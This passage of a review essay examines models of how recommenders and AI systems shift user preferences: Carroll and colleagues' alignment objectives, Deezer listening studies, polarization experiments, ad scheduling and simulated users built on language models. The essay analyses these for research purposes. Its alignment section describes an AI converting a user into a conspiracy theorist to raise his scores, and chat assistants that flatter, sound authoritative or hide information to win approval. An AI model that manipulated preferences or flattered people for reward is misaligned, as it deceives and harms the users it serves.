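Better forecasts would not settle whether initial preferences and random feeds are the right baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the initial-preference baseline "very crude" because people routinely change their minds. But Dean and Morgenstern took a similar approach. Lankireddy and colleagues describe their scheme as minimizing the effect of recommendations on a user's initial opinion.

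The random feed lets preferences change, but the result depends on how preferences work. In the mere-exposure simulations of Curmei and colleagues, random recommendations pulled users in every direction, and their preferences ended up hovering around zero. With γ = 0.1, the average preference vector shrinks by a tenth at each step and loses more than half its length in seven steps. The "natural" version of such a user has hardly any tastes, so their ratings would add almost nothing to Carroll's sum, whatever the recommender showed. The psychology that Curmei and colleagues call for therefore matters to Carroll's method too.

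A random feed also depends on what is in the catalogue. Carroll's simulation spreads content evenly over all tastes, but if three quarters of a platform's posts were celebrity gossip, the natural shift would be that of a person who sees mostly gossip.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize the question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They modify the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the way a person scores outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. Designers must then decide whether to use the person's current, earlier or later scores, or the scores the person might have had. They compare eight answers and find problems with all of them, including the one they attribute to Carroll's 2022 method.

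| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Changing people so that they give higher scores pays off |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those the person started with | It can lock them in, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | It rules out improving on the natural course and can still reward unwanted influence |
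| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | All that the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

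The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He hates it at first, so the first showing scores −100. After that he likes it, so each further showing scores 100, and the real-time total is positive by the third showing. Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only if the system learns his preferences before he is converted. If it learns them afterwards, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and will convert him again if he later changes his mind.

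Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, poses a bigger problem for the 2022 baselines. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. If left alone, he never tries poetry and so keeps the ambition. His initial and natural preferences therefore both favour an assistant that pushes him into poetry, where he would be lastingly unhappy. The three-part sum from 2022 also includes his current preferences, which would count against this, but whether they would outweigh the other two depends on the weights the designers choose.

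The paper also complicates the advice to keep recommenders myopic. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a myopic system will choose it, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system maximizing real-time scores over a long enough horizon will influence people whenever they would give higher scores on average after being changed.

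Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. They also concede that inaction can be hard to define in practice. A recommender has to show something, so the random feed was an attempt to approximate inaction.

### Chat assistants and recent criticism

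The same analysis applies to chat assistants. Developers commonly train them with human feedback. People compare the assistant's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by final preferences, because people judge each answer after reading it. An assistant can then win approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The researchers consider this account consistent with sycophancy, the documented tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

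Judging by initial preferences would have a different drawback. If a patient initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on those preferences may encourage those patterns, even if the patient would later have questioned them.

These arguments rest on very small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often. The examples also assume that the designers know everyone's preferences and how those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues reasonably say this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

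The objection to a fixed standard also appears in more recent papers. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds a common intuition in the research it covers that AI systems should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations rather than stay tied to a "static preference snapshot".

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with the tools that measure them. They cite people who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. If they are right, preferences may have no course of development free of outside influence for a random feed to reveal. They would instead ask whether a change in someone's preferences is coherent, grounded in good information and endorsed on reflection, and whether it leaves the person more capable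 and free of manipulation. To apply these tests, designers would have to decide which influences are legitimate, a judgment that Carroll's safe shifts were meant to let them postpone.

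## Tests on real users and the response in later research

Curmei and colleagues left testing their models on data to later research. They suggested estimating the effects from records of past behaviour or running experiments, either on a working recommender or in small studies with volunteers. Other researchers have since done both, but mostly not to test these particular models.

### Repeated listening on Deezer

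Mere exposure is the easiest of the three effects to look for in a platform's records, at least for music, because people replay songs far more often than they rewatch films. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, studied it at the streaming service Deezer, where they work. They took seven albums released on the same day in November 2021 and, over the next two months, followed listeners who came across one of the tracks 40 times. They counted an exposure as a listen if the listener let the track play for 30 seconds, and as a skip otherwise.

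The chance of a listen rose until around the twelfth exposure, then fell. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably already knew, the chance only fell. Psychologists call the first pattern an inverted U and commonly explain it by two opposing processes, growing familiarity and growing boredom.

The same group returned to the question with newer data in *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) and *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025).

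| Year of paper | Listeners | Tracks | What counts as a listen | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 125,000 | 124 | 30 seconds | About 12 exposures |
| 2023 | 52,000 | 13,700 | More than 80% of the track | Depends on total exposures; none in the lowest group |
| 2025 | 40,600 | 12,500 | 30 seconds | About 10 listens |

With the coefficients printed in the 2022 paper, the fitted chance of a listen rises by less than one percentage point, from 78.9% on the second exposure to 79.5% on the twelfth, and is roughly 75% on the fortieth. The researchers note that their curve does not match the data exactly. They also note that anyone who encounters a new track 40 times in two months is probably a fan of the artist, and fans have little room to become keener.

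In the 2023 paper, the researchers sorted listener-song pairs into four groups by total number of exposures. All four groups began with a listen rate of about 62%. The rate rose and then fell in the three groups with 17 or more exposures, but only fell in the group with 5 to 16. Sorting by total exposures, however, partly separates the songs that grew on people from those that didn't, so the results don't show whether ten more exposures would have made listeners in the lowest group like their songs better.

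In the 2025 data, listeners who dislike a song drop out early, so the average among those who remain can rise even if nobody's taste has changed. The later fall is harder to explain this way, since the people still playing a song after 30 listens should be the keenest. The records are therefore better evidence that listeners get bored with a song than that they grow to like it.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own exposure. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, which Sguerra and colleagues summarize, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. Ratings generally rose and then fell with repetition, but the curve for sounds bent the other way, which is a difficulty for a theory of music listening. Sguerra and colleagues also cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies of musical preference fit an inverted U or a segment of one. This is a lenient test, because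 a curve that only rises or only falls also counts as a segment.

All three Deezer papers measure behaviour, and a skip may mean that the listener has tired of the song or only that it doesn't suit the moment. The 2025 paper is largely about this difficulty. Sguerra and colleagues found, for example, that people were especially likely to play a song to the end about 24 hours after they last heard it, which looks more like a daily routine than a change of taste. When they gave more weight to plays that fit such regular patterns, the share of held-out songs that a standard recommender placed in its top ten rose slightly, from 2.39% to 2.47%.

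### What the curve does to the mere-exposure rule

In a short passage on related work in the 2023 paper, Sguerra and colleagues object to the rule that each exposure moves the user the same fraction of the way towards the item. They argue that discovering something new does not make people stop liking what they liked before, since "one can like both The Beatles and The Rolling Stones". They also argue that the rule leaves out saturation and so cannot produce the inverted U.

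The first objection is right about the formula, but its example is weaker than intended. Suppose the two bands had nothing in common, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). With γ = 0.1, a Beatles fan who starts at (1, 0) and hears only the Stones would rate the Stones higher after seven songs, 0.52 to 0.48. But a recommender would probably give two British rock bands of the 1960s similar vectors, and hearing one would then barely lower the fan's rating of the other. The objection is stronger for unrelated tastes, such as an interest in cooking that fades because the user has watched a lot of tennis.

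The second objection holds for a song played over and over. If the user first rates it below its squared length, each exposure closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Twelve exposures close 72% of the original gap, and the thirteenth still raises the rating. The rating levels off but never falls. Adding hedonic adaptation doesn't make it fall, because a steady pull towards a baseline only lowers the level at which the rating settles. The rating can fall if other songs draw the user away between plays, but Sguerra and colleagues already object to that displacement.

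Operant conditioning makes liking rise and then fall, because the listener comes to expect a song that used to be a pleasant surprise. In the simulations, the fall was abrupt and the user's interest later recovered, whereas the Deezer curves decline slowly. This difference is only weak evidence against conditioning, because the curves average over thousands of people and could look smooth even if each person's liking oscillated at a different time. Testing for oscillation would require following individual listeners.

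As an alternative, Sguerra and colleagues leave the user's vector where it is and change only the distance between one user and one song:

current distance = starting distance − step × sum over past listens of 1/√(time since the listen + constant),

with a minimum of zero. Each listen brings the song closer, and the effect fades with time, as a memory does. Interest is a quadratic function of the distance and peaks somewhere in the middle, so a song can be too unfamiliar or too familiar. A song that starts far away becomes more attractive with repetition, and one that starts close becomes less so.

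They tested the model by predicting whether a listener would play or skip a song at a given exposure. It reached a balanced accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing and 59.9% for assuming that the listener would do the same as last time. They did not include the rule of Curmei and colleagues in the comparison, so the result supports their model but does not show how much better it is than the one they criticize. They also acknowledge that in their model, hearing one song has no effect on interest in similar songs, a limitation that is almost the reverse of the fault they found.

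Curmei and colleagues had themselves stated several limits of their models. The models do not distinguish between seeing an item and consuming it, they give users preferences even for content those users have never encountered, and they leave out features specific to music, news or shopping. The Deezer records suggest that the first limit matters a good deal. A skipped song is an exposure without consumption, yet the mere-exposure rule would shift the listener's preferences towards it as much as towards a song played to the end.

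### Experiments that changed the recommendations

Researchers cannot easily use records of past behaviour to separate a recommender's effect on people from what they would have chosen anyway. They can do so with experiments that assign recommendations at random. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a recent set of such experiments with political videos.

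The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants first answered a survey. A week later they watched or skipped a starting video, then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix of both sides. They all took a second survey immediately afterward.

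The 2023 preprint covers three experiments with 7,851 people. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had minimal effects on their policy opinions. The version published in 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, covers four experiments with just under 9,000 people and reports no detectable polarizing effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

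This is good evidence against the idea that a short session of one-sided recommendations radicalizes the average viewer, especially because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. They say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. Liu and colleagues add that academic experiments face practical limits on how small an effect they can detect. On a platform with two billion users, a shift too small for such a study to detect could still matter.

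The difference between the two results is as relevant to models of preference change as the null finding. People watched different videos because they were offered different videos, which can happen without any change in taste. A platform that inferred preferences from viewing, without accounting for what it had offered, would have recorded a shift in preferences even though the surveys found hardly any.

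The experiments also suggest that preferences change too quickly in the simulations, at least for political opinions. With γ = 0.1, five exposures to the same item move a user 41% of the way to it. If opinions on the minimum wage followed that rule, a sample of 9,000 people would have been more than large enough to detect the change. The surveys measured people's opinions about the minimum wage, not their taste for videos about it, so the result counts against using the rule with that γ for political attitudes but leaves open how quickly people acquire a taste for a kind of content.

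This would probably not have surprised Curmei and colleagues. They had already pointed to audits of working platforms that found less extremism and polarization than theoretical models implied, and they hoped better models would explain the discrepancy.

The animosity in a feed may matter more than its political slant. Science Media Centre Spain published a researcher's comment on an experiment with social media feeds during the 2024 US election. In the researcher's view, changing people's exposure to the other side's ideas often does little, while changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable effect. The researcher also warns against generalizing from the size of the effect, because the participants' feeds were already full of politics, the campaign was at its most heated, and the experiment measured only short-term effects. The outcome is again closer to an attitude than to a taste.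 Still, it suggests that a preference model could miss the feature that affects people if its vectors record only a post's topic and political side.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a laboratory study that comes closer to measuring tastes. People listened to songs recommended by three systems of differing accuracy. They rated each song from 1 to 9 after hearing it, and rated their trust in the system every ten songs. The system's cue about whether they would like a song shifted their rating, depending on how much they trusted the system. A cue that they would dislike a song lowered their rating more when they trusted the system more.

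This is direct evidence that a recommender can change what people say they like, and none of the three formulas describes it. Under the mere-exposure rule, the effect depends only on the item, not on who recommends it. The conditioning rule comes closer because it includes expectations, but under that rule low expectations make a song a pleasant surprise and should raise its rating. In the laboratory, a negative prediction lowered ratings. However, participants rated each song immediately after hearing it, so the ratings may reflect a passing judgment rather than a lasting change in taste.

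### How later papers use the preference models

Some papers cite the preference models mainly as background for their own work. Lankireddy and colleagues present them as one of two approaches to modelling users, then build a separate model in which users' preferences move toward what is recommended. They find that an algorithm that mostly repeats what has worked, instead of trying alternatives, can polarize those preferences. This agrees with the simulations of mere exposure, where the greedy recommender fixed users on one item, but it also comes from a model and not from a test on people.

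In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues cite Curmei and colleagues for the proposal to connect preference models with known psychological effects, but take their update rule from other research. The rule moves users towards the items they select while giving weight to their inherent preferences, so it resembles mere exposure combined with hedonic adaptation. Unlike the mere-exposure rule, it ignores items that users see but don't choose.

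Chee and colleagues study a recommender that never shows harmful content, but whose users may find such content elsewhere if they reject its suggestions. They prove that if tastes are fixed, showing the items users are most likely to click on both maximizes clicks and minimizes harm, because a user who clicks on a suggestion is not looking elsewhere. This is no longer guaranteed when selections change tastes. For example, a harmless but popular video might move someone's tastes towards harmful videos that they later look for on their own. In simulations that started from MovieLens ratings and used IMDb's parental guidelines to decide which films were harmful, algorithms that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

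Sarah Dean, who wrote the 2021 audit with Curmei and Recht, also co-wrote this paper. The audit measures what users can get the recommender to show them by changing their ratings, whereas in the model of Chee and colleagues users can ignore the recommender and choose for themselves. A low reachability score constrains users less if they can easily find the item elsewhere.

Advertising provides the most direct borrowing. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, take up all three effects in order to work out when to show people advertisements. The gain from showing an ad is

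B(number of earlier ads) − γ × sum over earlier ads of δ^(time since that ad).

The researchers borrow the names of the effects from the 2022 paper more than the formulas. The function B represents both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, and each further ad adds less to it. The second term represents annoyance. The researchers call it operant conditioning, although it leaves out the surprise that drove conditioning in the 2022 paper.

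Darmasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of ads, the best timing depends only on δ. When δ is small, annoyance fades quickly and the ads should be spread almost evenly. When δ is large, more ads should go at the very beginning and end, with the rest evenly spaced in between. They credit Curmei and colleagues with observing that δ is 0.98 in real-world settings.

This appears to be a mistake. The 2022 paper contains no test on data from real users, and its δ describes how quickly a user's past ratings stop influencing expectations, not how quickly annoyance at an ad fades. It also applies per round of recommendations, while the δ for ads applies per unit of time. With δ at 0.98, an ad shown ten units ago still causes 82% of its original annoyance. At 0.7, the bottom of the range that the researchers take from other studies, it causes 3%. The effect also depends on whether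 a unit is a minute or a day. The researchers' own evaluation compares schedules within the model, so it could not reveal a wrong value.

The purpose has changed too. Curmei and colleagues had misgivings about deliberately changing people's preferences, but that is an advertiser's goal, and a model of how exposure changes people is just as useful for achieving it.

### Simulated users built on language models

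Researchers can also get around the shortage of real users by having a language model play them. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a persona with an age, an occupation and a personality inferred from a person's rating history. The simulated user browses recommendations, rates films and keeps a memory of what it has watched. The paper does not cite Curmei and colleagues, but it also tests the same effect.

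In that test, the recommender offered 50 simulated users only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations, the users rated 500 randomly chosen films. Their ratings of action and horror films went up, particularly after more than 20 pages, and their ratings of very different genres generally went down. Bougie and Watanabe conclude that their system can replicate the exposure effect, but call for further validation on other datasets.

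The simulation reproduces the effect, but the test doesn't validate it, because no people went through the same 50 pages for comparison. The researchers did compare the simulated users with people in other ways. For instance, the simulation predicted the results of 55 online trials of food recommendations better than earlier simulators did. But those trials measured how many pages people visited, and a simulation can predict that well even if its users' tastes don't change as people's do.

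The result also has a simpler explanation. The simulated users rate films using their memories, which after 50 pages are full of action and horror. A language model given such a history may just infer that it is playing a fan of those genres.

The simulated users also behaved more as the mere-exposure rule predicts than as Deezer's listeners did. Their interest in the repeated genres was still higher after 50 pages, with no reported sign of boredom, and their interest in other genres fell, the displacement that Sguerra and colleagues consider unrealistic. The comparison is loose, since people may tire of a song much sooner than of a genre. Agreement between a formula and a language model would also be poor evidence that either is accurate. Bougie and Watanabe themselves advise against substituting simulated users for human input in studies.

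*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) specifies more of the psychology by hand. Its simulated users have three internal states, motivated by the ideas of mental reserves, emotional satisfaction and how well content fits a person's self-image. Each state is a number between 0 and 1 that formulas update after every item, using quantities such as novelty, mental effort and how much similar content the user has already consumed. The researchers describe the states as part of the model and their psychological interpretations as starting assumptions. If a simulated user tires of similar videos, it is because the researchers wrote a formula for saturation, much as Curmei and colleagues wrote one for familiarity.
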